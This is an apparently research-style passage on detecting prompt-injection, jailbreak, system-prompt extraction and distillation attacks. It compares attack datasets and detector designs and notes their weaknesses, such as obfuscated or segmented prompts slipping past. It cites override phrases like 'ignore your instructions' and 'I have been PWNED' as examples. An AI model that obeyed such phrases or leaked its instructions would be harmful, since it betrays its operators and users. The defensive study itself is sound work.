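Extracting training data harms authors and publishers, and people whose personal details were in the data. Ahmed and colleagues report that in two American copyright cases, the judges noted that the plaintiffs hadn't brought compelling evidence that the models reproduced training text. A German court found that both the extracted text and its encoding in the model could infringe copyright, but the ruling was under appeal when the paper appeared. Courts may also consider whether the user needed a jailbreak or only a simple request to extract the text.

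A single prompt gives a detector little evidence of whether it is extractive. A student who asks for the next paragraph of a novel may be checking a quotation, and the novel may be out of copyright. The request extracts memorised text only if the model has memorised the passage, which the prompt doesn't show. If the student pastes in a paragraph and asks the model to repeat it, a matching answer isn't evidence of memorisation, because the model can copy the paragraph from the prompt.

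A model can reproduce even text that the user didn't supply without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on Wikipedia entries. When the test required only a short passage to match, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the sequences from its training data, but also 1.84 per cent of sequences that it couldn't have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation would therefore have occurred without memorisation, presumably because some text is easy to predict.

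The form of a prompt affects how much memorised text a model reproduces. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared ordinary sentences with prompts that contained the start of a training document, using open models. On its scale, a score of 0.5 means that neither the input being tested nor the document openings drew out more text. Ordinary sentences drew out far less near-verbatim text than the openings, scoring between 0.017 and 0.201. But with no prompt or only a minimal cue, six of the eight scores were 0.5 or higher. Models can therefore reproduce some memorised text when nobody has tried to extract it.

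### Abilities copied by distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls "adversarial distillation".

The distiller asks the model to write code, analyse data or grade answers, and gets the same useful reply as any other customer. No single answer has to contain anything confidential. The model's developer loses part of the advantage it paid for, because a competitor can build similar abilities at lower cost. OpenAI also argues that the copy may lack the original's safeguards, and that harmless answers about programming could teach it skills useful in cyberattacks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in preventing copies, but the safety argument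 doesn't depend on that interest.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in normal work. Anthropic's example of a prompt, which resembles those it saw, tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that this may seem benign on its own. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

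Whether a prompt is extractive therefore depends on the pattern of requests and on what the sender does with the answers. Suppose two companies send the data-analyst prompt. One puts the answer in a report for its managers, and the other adds it to a training set. A labeller who sees only the prompt must mark both uses as attacks or both as harmless, and will be wrong about one of them. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because the companies differ only in what they do after the model answers.

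Sometimes the distiller sends no prompt. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have acquired logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. China has publicly rejected the US claims about distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes similar accusations and advises developers to watch accounts, networks and usage as well as prompts.

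Requests for a model's hidden reasoning are an exception. Such a prompt can be evidence by itself, much like prompt C, because it asks for something the developer doesn't give to ordinary users. Many models generate intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often hide these steps because they are especially valuable as training data. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users in July 2026, though some may have failed.

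Trade secret law may distinguish the two cases in a similar way. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in a commentary that ordinary answers are hard to protect as trade secrets because anyone with an account can get them. It adds that the situation would be different if distillers could obtain full reasoning that the developer had kept private.

### Should a system prompt be secret?

Calling prompt C an attack assumes that the supplier is entitled to hide its instructions. Suppliers have commercial reasons to do so. *SoK* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a nutrition company that developed a prompt for explaining complicated dietary ideas to the public. A competitor that obtained the prompt could offer the same service without paying for the research. Nayan and colleagues add a security reason, since a leaked prompt can expose an application's safety rules and help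 an attacker plan the next attempt.

Users have reasons to want the rules disclosed. If the supplier's assistant tells a customer she can't have a refund, she may want to know whether her contract says so or whether the supplier has told the assistant to discourage claims. She can't judge the advice properly without knowing whose interests it serves. Her case for disclosure is strongest for rules that affect how the assistant treats her, and weaker for clever wording that took the supplier months to write.

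Some developers publish their system prompts. Anthropic began doing so for its Claude chat apps in 2024, and xAI for its Grok assistant in 2025. This lets outsiders check the stated rules, but it doesn't prove that the model follows them or that nothing else has been added to the context.

OWASP's security guidance, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords and other credentials out of it. An operator can follow this advice and still prefer that competitors not read its prompt, as long as a leak would have no serious consequences.

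The supplier doesn't follow that advice at present, because it relies solely on the model following its instructions to protect the 12 per cent limit. It could move the limit to a separate program that checks the customer's account and returns one approved offer. The model would then not receive the limit, and a successful prompt C would reveal only the remaining instructions. The supplier might still want to record such prompts, but it would have less reason to block them and risk turning away its own engineer.

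If the supplier published those instructions, prompt C would be a request for a public document, and flagging it would be a false positive. The same words would still be an attack on an assistant whose operator keeps its prompt confidential. A detector sold to both operators can't label C correctly for both without access to their policies.

Prompt D is harmless under either policy, since the refund rules are public and the supplier has told the assistant to quote them. But a customer could ask in almost the same words which rules apply to discounts. While the discount limit is still in the system prompt, a full answer would reveal it, even if the customer only wanted to know whether she qualified.

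## The labelled datasets

To train a detector for the electricity supplier, a developer needs thousands of prompts labelled "attack" or "harmless". Researchers get them mainly by running games in which players attack a model, collecting jailbreaks posted online, having a language model write prompts, or using conversations with real users. Each method produces too many prompts of some kinds and too few of others.

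### Games and competitions

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game that simulates a bank. Each player protects an account with a secret access code and two pieces of text, which the game places before and after whatever a visitor types. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, must answer "access granted" when someone enters the code. Other players see neither the code nor the protective text. They try to make the model leak the code ("prompt extraction") or grant access without it ("prompt hijacking"), and they take some of the account's money if they get in.

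The researchers released 126,808 attacks, nearly everything players submitted, including failed attempts. Only 69,906 were distinct. Players borrowed from the attacks that had beaten their own accounts, so techniques spread in waves. At first most players simply asked for access. Later many adopted the same role-play, and after that a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled badly. The researchers also made high-ranked players follow restrictions when attacking weaker accounts, such as writing without vowels, which few attackers outside the game would have reason to do.

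*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the HackAPrompt competition, which had more than 2,800 participants and $37,500 in prizes. Participants had to make a model print either the phrase "I have been PWNED" or a hidden key, in ten tasks modelled on applications such as a translation bot. The organisers chose fixed targets so that a program could check for success and nobody had to produce harmful text.

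The competition's organisers published two sets of prompts. Participants submitted 41,596 prompts, of which 83.2 per cent succeeded, and tried out another 560,161 in a test interface, of which 7.7 per cent succeeded. The submissions are mostly finished attacks, while the test prompts show participants' trial and error. The competition's rules influenced both sets. Some tasks blocked words such as "PWNED", which gave participants a reason to disguise them, and the scoring favoured short prompts, so participants shortened theirs as the deadline approached.

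Gandalf and Mosscap are games in which the player tries to get a secret password out of a model instructed to protect it. The data for both comes from Lakera, a security company. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, released 279,000 attacks from Gandalf, each labelled by whether it extracted the password. They argue that fixed test sets make defences look too strong because the attacks in them don't adapt, whereas a Gandalf player reads the model's reply and tries again.

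All these games over-represent persistent players with one narrow goal and nothing to lose. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a review by a company that sells detectors, warns that a developer who concentrates on HackAPrompt data will end up with a "PWNED detector". Someone who wants the supplier's discount limit has no reason to write "PWNED". But the games do record how attackers adapt, which is hard to observe elsewhere. The Tensor Trust data includes player IDs and timestamps, so a researcher can follow one player from the first failed attempt to the successful one.

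### Prompts from the web, from models and from real users

Researchers collect jailbreaks that people share on forums and chat servers. Schulhoff and colleagues mention one team that gathered 78 jailbreaks and sorted them by hand, and another that analysed 6,387 prompts from four platforms over six months. These collections over-represent prompts that are famous and easy to reuse, and they leave out working prompts that attackers keep private.

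Posted jailbreaks also go out of date. Model developers fix the weaknesses that well-known prompts exploit, and detector developers train on the same prompts. HiddenLayer finds that many datasets contain too many weak versions of "Do Anything Now", a widely copied persona prompt. A detector can get a high score on such data by recognising attacks that no longer work.

A language model can write prompts much faster than people can. SPML, a large set of generated attacks on chatbots, is one of the main sources for later benchmarks. Generation can fill gaps, such as types of attack that few people have posted. Researchers also generate harmless prompts, as in NotInject, whose prompts contain words that are common in attacks. But a model tends to reuse its own vocabulary and sentence patterns. A real customer might misspell "tariff", paste in half a bill and ask two questions at once, but a generated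 set will contain few prompts like that unless somebody asks for them.

Prompts from real traffic have irregularities that prompts written for a test lack. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, is one source of them, but it over-represents harmless prompts and the habits of people who used the service it came from. Attacks are rare in most traffic, so researchers have to read many prompts to find them or use an existing detector to pick out candidates. A dataset built with a detector will lack the attacks that the detector misses.

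A dataset's description can also make it sound more like everyday traffic than it is. Shire and Kim say that two public datasets, Qualifire and deepset, come from real deployments. But HiddenLayer says the attacks in deepset mainly try to provoke politically biased statements, something the supplier's customers would seldom have reason to do.

### Ten datasets compared

The table covers ten datasets that researchers use to train or test detectors. Most of the figures come from the papers that introduced the datasets. The figures for Qualifire and deepset come from HiddenLayer, and those for AdvBench and WildJailbreak come from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study that combines 18 datasets. These two sources give different sizes for Mosscap, with 224,000 extraction attempts in Fomin and 280,000 rows in HiddenLayer.

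| Dataset | Origin | Size | Share of attacks | What the positive label means | Language | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust | game | 126,808 | all | a player sent it to break into an account | players' choice | single, linked by player |
| HackAPrompt | competition | 601,757 | no attack label; 13% succeeded | the model printed the target text | several | single |
| Gandalf | game | 279,000 | all | the password came out | players' choice | repeated attempts |
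| Mosscap | game | 224,000 or 280,000 | no label; Fomin counts all | a player typed it | several | single |
| Qualifire | real deployments, according to Shire and Kim | 5,000 | 40% | injection or role-play jailbreak | mostly English | single |
| deepset | real deployments, according to Shire and Kim | 662 | 37% | override, or attempt to provoke political bias | English, German, French | single |
| AdvBench | research test set | 520 | all | request for harmful content | English | single |
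| WildJailbreak | research test set | 2,210 in Fomin's benchmark | 90.5% | harmful request behind a role-play or similar device | English | single |
| PIDS-Bench, main corpus | public datasets and generated prompts | 35,000 | 52% | override, other manipulation, or attempt to obtain protected content | English | single |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | student exercise | 1,364 conversations | all; 14% succeeded | a student tried to break the model's limits | Italian, some English | single and multiple |

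The largest datasets come from games, and none of them includes a set of harmless prompts that a developer could use for training. The datasets with both kinds of prompt contain a much higher proportion of attacks than a normal website receives. Precision measured on Qualifire, where 40 per cent of prompts are attacks, would therefore be much higher than in practice.

### Building PIDS-Bench

PIDS-Bench combines these sources in a single benchmark. Shire and Kim started with 9,225 attacks from three public datasets: 8,423 from SPML, 676 from Qualifire and 126 from deepset. These make up about half of the 18,363 attacks in the main corpus. The other half are "template-derived", meaning that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote three paraphrases of an existing attack, and each paraphrase kept the original's label and subtype.

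Shire and Kim say they added these paraphrases because they had few examples of encoded attacks and tool injection, and that the paraphrases are concentrated in those two subtypes. Their totals don't fit that description well. The two subtypes contain about 3,500 prompts, or 19 per cent of the attacks, but the dataset has about 9,100 template-derived attacks. Most of the template-derived attacks must therefore belong to other subtypes, so a good score on direct overrides, for example, may also partly reflect generated text.

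The 16,637 harmless prompts came from four public collections of questions and instructions, except for 1,831 that the researchers generated from templates. Almost half came from Stanford Alpaca. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each prompt one to three times under instructions to preserve its meaning, and the corpus contains only the rewritten versions.

Paraphrases create a problem when researchers divide a corpus into parts for training and testing. Suppose that the corpus contains prompt B and three rewordings of it. If two versions go into training and two into the test, a detector can pass by recognising text it has nearly seen before. Shire and Kim therefore treated each original and everything derived from it as one family, and kept the whole family in the same part. They also removed exact and near duplicates. The main corpus then had three parts:

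- 27,093 prompts for training
- 3,989 for validation, which they used to choose thresholds for the three detectors that they trained themselves
- 3,918 for the final test.

They also built five "stress sets", each aimed at a different weakness:

| Stress set | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Hard benign | 1,472 | harmless prompts about security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models |
| Obfuscated attacks | 405 | attacks from the test part with swapped or invisible characters |
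| Balanced subtypes | 2,297 | up to 200 attacks of each subtype and 1,200 harmless prompts |
| Domain shift | 2,000 | attacks and harmless text in medical, legal, financial and programming language |
| Structural shift | 1,998 | attacks and harmless prompts in three unusual formats |

The hard-benign set consists of benign lookalikes. Shire and Kim took 872 of them from public collections, choosing by topic so that no detector's mistakes influenced the selection. They wrote the other 600 in eight groups of 75, including security lessons, fiction and technical documentation. Prompt E, from the supplier's trainer, would fit among the security lessons.

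Two of the other sets test less than their names might suggest. The disguises in the obfuscated set also appear in the training data, so a detector that does well has only handled disguises it was trained on. For the structural set, Shire and Kim placed prompts inside a data format, surrounded them with padding, or put an official-looking instruction in front. They acknowledge that adding the instruction could change the correct label of a borderline harmless prompt, and no independent annotator checked whether it had.

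One of PIDS-Bench's two authors reviewed 200 prompts from the hard-benign set and confirmed 197 as harmless. A second annotator, who couldn't see the earlier labels, agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases. The two agreed only 75.5 per cent of the time on whether a harmless prompt was close to the subject of security. The attack and harmless labels in the larger main corpus had no comparable audit.

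Every file in PIDS-Bench is frozen and has a published checksum, a code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Laboratories that report results on the benchmark can compare checksums to confirm that they used the same prompts.

### One prompt, three labels

A developer who merges several datasets also combines their different definitions of an attack. AdvBench consists of outright requests for harmful content. In the audit of PIDS-Bench, an injection had to be an explicit attempt to override, redirect or manipulate the model. Fomin counts every prompt from Mosscap as malicious.

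The three schemes give these labels to the supplier's six prompts and to the customer's question about how to make a meter under-record. The last column assumes that a player typed the prompt during the password game.

| Prompt | Harmful request | Override attempt | Move in a password game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bill) | harmless | harmless | attack |
| B (drop the rules) | harmless | attack | attack |
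| C (print the instructions) | harmless | harmless | attack |
| D (refund rules) | harmless | harmless | attack |
| E (trainer) | harmless | harmless | attack |
| F (encoded string) | harmless | harmless | attack |
| Meter question | attack | harmless | attack |

No prompt gets the same label under all three schemes. Prompt B is the clearest attack of the six, but it isn't flagged under the first scheme because the user asks for nothing harmful. Even within PIDS-Bench, Prompt C could be labelled two ways. It fits the data-exfiltration subtype, so it would count as an attack in the main corpus, but it doesn't meet the audit's definition of an injection.

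The last column is plausible because players do type harmless things, such as greeting the model, asking what the game is about or testing whether it answers ordinary questions. HiddenLayer describes Mosscap as an unlabelled mixture of malicious and benign prompts and recommends against using it as a benchmark. A detector trained with every Mosscap prompt labelled as an attack learns to classify some greetings as attacks.

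Labelling by success, as in Gandalf, removes the greetings but creates different errors. A player might use five prompts to find out how the model describes its password, then extract it with the sixth. Only the sixth counts as a success, although the earlier five were part of the same attempt. In the HackAPrompt test interface, more than nine in ten prompts would count as failures, though many were serious attempts.

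HiddenLayer also sent samples from four datasets to three language models and counted refusals. The models refused HackAPrompt's prompts much less often than the attacks in Qualifire or in a small multilingual dataset. HiddenLayer took this as a sign that HackAPrompt's attacks are weak. The test is rough, as HiddenLayer acknowledges, because models also don't refuse strong attacks that succeed.

The simplest way to limit the confusion is to use more than two labels. HiddenLayer's review includes a public dataset of 60,000 prompts that labels harmless prompts, injections and direct requests for harmful behaviour separately. The supplier could train its manipulation detector on the injections and leave the harmful requests to another filter. If the publisher had labelled both "malicious", the supplier would have to separate them by hand.

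### Datasets with only one label

Fomin's benchmark has 17 datasets, counting Gandalf and Mosscap as one. Six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. The harmless text includes 10,000 emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

Suppose the supplier trains a detector on Mosscap as the attacks and the Enron emails as the harmless prompts. The easiest differences to learn between the two have nothing to do with manipulation. Mosscap players keep mentioning passwords, while office workers write greetings, dates and signatures. A detector that learned only to block messages mentioning passwords and allow those with signatures would label nearly all of the training data correctly. But on the supplier's website, it would block a customer who had forgotten the password to her online account, and it might allow an attack written like an office email.

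An ordinary test on prompts from the same two datasets wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the shortcut would work there too. Fomin found that detectors did markedly worse on a dataset left out of training.

A dataset with both labels can have the same weakness if its attacks and harmless prompts come from different sources. In PIDS-Bench, nearly all the public attacks come from SPML, and most of the harmless prompts come from two collections of instructions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all the harmless prompts from those collections, but Shire and Kim describe no similar rewriting of the public attacks. A detector could therefore learn to treat GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign that a prompt is harmless. The template-derived attacks should make that shortcut less reliable, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too.

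Developers can make such shortcuts less useful by matching the harmless prompts to the attacks. If the attacks are short, informal and about passwords, many of the harmless prompts should be too. For example, developers could pair Mosscap's attacks with real requests for a password reset. Single-label datasets still work well for measuring either recall or the false-positive rate on its own.

### Italian conversations

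Attack data in languages other than English is scarce, and much of what exists is translated. Giarrusso and colleagues cite MultiJail, a set of English jailbreaks translated by hand into nine languages, including Italian. A translation keeps the original author's tricks and assumptions, so it may not resemble what an Italian would write. MultiJail also contains only single prompts, labelled by type of harm but not by technique.

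Giarrusso and colleagues collected attacks written mainly in Italian. Forty-eight master's students in Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their nine tasks included provoking biased answers, getting the model to reveal a hidden word and extracting parts of its system prompt. The students produced 1,364 conversations, averaging about three adversarial prompts each, and the attacks succeeded in 185 of them.

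The researchers labelled the techniques in each conversation by hand and allowed several labels at once, which suits attacks that combine, for example, a persona with an order to ignore earlier instructions. Role-play and fiction appeared in 51 per cent of the conversations. In 110 conversations the student used no technique and just asked, and seven of those attempts worked. A detector that looks for manipulation would find none in these 110 conversations, even though the students were trying to get around the model's limits.

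The dataset has no harmless conversations, so a developer can use it to measure recall in Italian but not the false-positive rate. The attacks also come from a narrow group, students on one course who attacked one small model to complete set tasks. For English, the paper lists two public datasets of multi-turn conversations, each with labels for seven techniques.

### Extraction and real traffic

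Extraction is poorly covered too. Fomin's benchmark has only two sources of extraction data, Mosscap and 114 prompts from Gandalf, and both use the same system prompt and password. PIDS-Bench has about 2,400 prompts in its data-exfiltration subtype. When Giarrusso and colleagues tested a detector on their successful attacks, they left out the hidden-word tasks, the system-prompt tasks and a third type because they considered the user's malicious intent too subjective to judge. This left 91 of the 185 successful conversations.

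Toyer and colleagues labelled extraction without judging intent. They counted an attack as possible extraction if the model printed the access code, or if the player entered the correct code straight afterwards. The second rule catches answers that only hinted at the code. Together, the two rules produced 2,326 candidates. They then paired these with well-made defences, kept the pairs in which the attack worked against at least two of three models, and checked the remaining pairs by hand, which left 569 examples.

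This works because the game has one secret, and players prove they have it by using it. The supplier's assistant has several secrets, including a discount limit, customers' addresses and perhaps a carelessly stored password, and someone who learns the limit doesn't have to reveal that they know it. None of the ten datasets covers requests for other customers' records in any depth. The datasets also omit distillation, because its individual prompts look like ordinary work.

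Real conversations that users have agreed to share would help with all of these gaps, but researchers can't always pass them on. The licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M forbids republishing its text. Shire and Kim took 664 of their hard-benign prompts from it, so they published a digital fingerprint of each prompt instead of its text. A researcher with a licensed copy can use the fingerprints to restore the missing text.

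The supplier could build a small dataset of its own, but it would have to ask customers for permission, remove names and account numbers, and have the prompts labelled by staff who know which rules are public and which users are engineers. HiddenLayer recommends testing on the application itself, since an effective attack there is likely to look more like normal traffic than anything in a public dataset. HiddenLayer sells such testing, but the advice is sound. The supplier's dataset would still contain few attacks, because people who plan to trick the assistant are less likely to agree to be recorded.

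## Detectors that read only the text

Once the electricity supplier has labelled prompts, its developer has to choose a type of detector. The simplest searches a prompt for suspicious phrases, and the most complex passes the prompt to a second language model with instructions for judging it. All these detectors use only the text, unlike probes, which read a language model's internal activations.

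### Keyword rules

A keyword rule searches the text of a prompt for listed phrases and returns a match or no match. Developers usually write the phrases as regular expressions, a notation that covers variants, so one rule can find "ignore" followed within five words by "instructions" or "rules". *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source detectors from Meta to which developers can add their own regular expressions.

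The search takes a fraction of a millisecond, and staff can see which rule matched. But a rule catches prompt B only if the prompt contains a listed phrase, and it also matches harmless text. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, collected harmless prompts from Singapore's public-service chatbots. One user told the bot to ignore all the previous prompts except the first, then asked about claiming a taxi fare to work. Another pasted in a settings file with several lines beginning with "Ignore" and asked whether the file needed one more entry.

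Rules work best on text that has a fixed form and no everyday use, such as the control markers that separate messages.

### Perplexity filters

Some automated attack tools produce strings of characters that no person would write. A perplexity filter detects such text by measuring how unlikely it is. A small language model reads the prompt and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of *n* tokens:

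perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(token | earlier tokens) )

Suppose the model gives the four tokens of an ordinary question probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The perplexity is about 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Four tokens of random characters might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.001, which gives a perplexity of 1,000. A filter with a threshold of 200 would flag only the random characters.

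The perplexity filter needs one pass through a language model, which can be much smaller than the one that answers customers. It gets two of the supplier's six prompts wrong. It passes prompt B because the prompt is fluent English, and it flags prompt F, a developer's request for help with an encoded string, because the string has a high perplexity. Typing errors, or a language that the small model handles poorly, can also raise the perplexity. Researchers still use these filters as a baseline for newer methods, for example in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025).

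### Word weights, with prompts B and E as an example

A word-weight model reduces a prompt to the set of words it contains. Each word has a weight, which is positive if the word points towards an attack and negative if it points towards a harmless prompt. The model adds up the weights and turns the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1. The usual method is logistic regression:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

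score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is 1 if a word appears in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is the word's weight, and *b* is a starting value that is the same for every prompt. Training sets *b* and the weights to match the scores to the labels as closely as possible.

Suppose prompt B tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and rules, while prompt E asks, for a staff course, how an override attack makes an assistant ignore its instructions and rules. The weights below are invented, and any word not listed has a weight of zero.

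| | Weight | Prompt B | Prompt E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| ignore | +2.2 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| instructions | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| rules | +1.3 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| override | +1.1 | | +1.1 |
| staff | −0.4 | | −0.4 |
| course | −0.5 | | −0.5 |
| **Total (*z*)** | | **2.1** | **2.3** |
| **Score** | | **0.89** | **0.91** |

With a threshold of 0.80, the detector flags both. The three shared words add 5.1 to each total, whether they form an order or a question. E scores higher than B, so any threshold that flags B also flags E.

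If the developer added many harmless prompts like E to the training data, training would lower the weights of "ignore" and "instructions", but this would lower B's score as well. Giving weights to pairs of words helps somewhat, since "ignore your" is more typical of an order than "ignore its". The same invented weights give prompt C a score of only 0.20, because "instructions" is the only word in it that adds to the score, so the detector misses the request for the hidden instructions.

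The calculation takes far less than a millisecond, and staff can read off which words caused a false alarm. Small neural networks can combine features in more flexible ways, but they also have limits. *GuardNet* (2026) combines several such networks and reports results as F1, a measure that joins precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

During development, the networks reached an F1 of about 0.95 on most data sources but only about 0.65 on BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful content. The paper treats the BeaverTails score as a hard limit for shallow models.

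### Classifiers on sentence embeddings

A detector can use a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole text, instead of individual words. A paraphrase of prompt B may then get a high score even if it shares no words with B. But prompt E is still a problem because it is about the same subject as B and its embedding may be close to B's.

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a detector of this type that runs on the operator's own computers. It processes a prompt in four steps:

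1. A set of patterns searches for encoded text and decodes it, which takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.
2. A model with about 33 million parameters turns each token into 384 numbers. The software averages them over all the tokens and scales the result to a standard length.
3. A classifier turns the 384 averages into a score. One version uses the logistic regression formula above, with the averages in place of the *x* values.
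4. The application blocks the prompt if the score is at least 0.25.

The researchers trained the classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts from one source and 13,000 harmless prompts from another. They tested them on 2,568 harmful prompts from three other sources and 2,000 harmless ones. The best of the seven classifiers, which combines many small decision trees, had 95.9 per cent recall and 95.2 per cent precision. Logistic regression had 94.7 per cent recall and flagged 5.4 per cent of harmless prompts. The labels mark harm rather than manipulation.

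The paper's summary gives a recall of 95.9 per cent and a delay of 37.6 milliseconds, but these figures come from different classifiers. The delay also excludes overheads. In the full pipeline, the classifier with the best recall took 70 milliseconds on average, and the slowest 1 per cent of prompts took more than 460. Ahmed and colleagues also rank detectors by an efficiency score, which is recall divided by the logarithm of the delay. A program that instantly flagged every prompt would rank first because the score does not include false alarms.

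They then tested the best classifier on three types of disguised attack. It detected all 60 harmful prompts with nonsense characters at the end. It also detected all 100 encoded prompts, but only 7 per cent when the researchers switched off the decoding step. It detected none of the 60 prompts that hid a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure. The researchers report that, at a threshold of 0.03, it would have detected all 60 with no false alarms.

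Other figures in the paper conflict with that claim. The paper reports that most of those 60 scores fall between 0.019 and 0.023, which is also below the lower threshold, and that the highest score of any harmless test prompt is 0.027. There would then be no false alarms at a threshold of 0.25, but a precision of 95.2 per cent implies about 124. The design is reasonable and the speed is plausible, but developers should test the thresholds before using them.

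### Fine-tuned encoders

Reflex-Guard keeps the embedding model fixed and trains only the small classifier at the end on labelled prompts. Fine-tuning also changes the embedding model.

An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once and produces a list of numbers for each token. These numbers depend on all the other tokens, so "ignore" can get different numbers in an order than in a question about orders. This gives an encoder a chance of separating prompts B and E, which a word-weight model doesn't have. DeBERTa, a family of encoders from Microsoft, is the basis of many detectors. A developer fine-tunes one as follows:

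1. Take an encoder that has already learned general patterns of language from a large amount of text.
2. Add a small output layer that turns its numbers into a score, *p*.
3. Feed in a batch of labelled prompts and calculate the loss for each one, −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)], where *y* is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt.
4. Change every weight in the network slightly, in the direction that reduces the average loss.
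5. Repeat with further batches, and stop when results on separate validation prompts no longer improve.

If prompt E is labelled harmless and gets a score of 0.91, its loss is −ln(0.09), or about 2.4. If training brings the score down to 0.10, the loss falls to about 0.1. A confident mistake therefore changes the weights much more than a prompt the encoder already classifies correctly.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's first Prompt Guard, a multilingual DeBERTa model with 86 million parameters, fine-tuned to recognise two classes, direct jailbreaks and instructions hidden in outside data. For Prompt Guard 2, Chennabasappa and colleagues narrowed the target to explicit jailbreak techniques and added more varied data. They also changed the loss so that the detector would raise fewer false alarms on unfamiliar text, and made it harder for attackers to evade detection by breaking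 up words.

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. On a data-centre GPU, the larger version takes 92 milliseconds to process 512 tokens and the smaller takes 19 milliseconds. In Meta's private test, the smaller version detected 88.7 per cent of English attacks, about nine percentage points less than the larger version at the same false-positive rate.

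The 512-token limit, somewhat under 400 English words, is a problem for long prompts. A customer might paste in several bills and a question, 1,300 tokens in all. If the software cuts off the excess, the detector never reads the last 788 tokens and misses any attack there. If the application instead splits the prompt, as Meta advises, the detector reads all of it in three segments, and the application can flag the prompt if any segment reaches the threshold.

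This takes about three times as much computing, and each segment is another chance of a false alarm. If the detector flags 1 per cent of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent, of harmless prompts with three segments, and 18 per cent of those with twenty. A cut can also separate a quotation from its explanation. If the supplier's trainer explains an attack in one segment and quotes it in the next, the second segment on its own looks like prompt B. Overlapping segments reduce this risk but require more computing.

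Long prompts slow down other encoders too. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) timed 33 detectors and filters. PIGuard, another fine-tuned encoder, took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on five datasets and 1.1 seconds on a sixth, which contained long jailbreaks from the web.

### Safety models

A safety model is a larger language model, often with 1 to 12 billion parameters, that developers have fine-tuned to apply a content policy. Meta's Llama Guard reads the user's prompt together with a list of harm categories. It generates either "safe", or "unsafe" and a category code. An application that needs a score can use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe".

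Llama Guard would probably flag the user who asks how to make an electricity meter under-record, and pass the one who orders the assistant to abandon its rules and write poems. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a competing product, tested three versions of Llama Guard on English prompt injections:

| Version | Recall | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 68% | 21 ms |
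| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 71% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 66% | 86 ms |

The largest version was the slowest and had the lowest recall. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 detected 70.4 per cent of outright harmful requests, which it is meant to catch, and flagged 2 per cent of the 300 harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard, a safety model from Alibaba, detected 94.9 per cent of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless prompts. The choice of safety model therefore matters at least as much as the choice to use this type of detector.

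Safety models also adapt poorly to an operator's own rules. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested several on custom criteria, such as harm to a company's brand. On average they did worse than an ordinary chat model of similar size, and ShieldGemma, Google's safety model, did little better than guessing. The supplier could not expect such a model to enforce a rule about its confidential discount limit.

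### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training on labelled prompts. The developer writes instructions that define an attack, the application adds the user's prompt to them, and a general language model generates a verdict. Because the judge is a language model, the user's text can influence its verdict.

The developer can put the supplier's own policy in the judge's instructions, including the fact that the refund rules are public. But a judge is usually much slower than an encoder, and if it runs on another company's servers, customers' messages have to be sent there. A judge can also give different verdicts on identical prompts, as Le and colleagues found even after setting their judges to be as consistent as possible.

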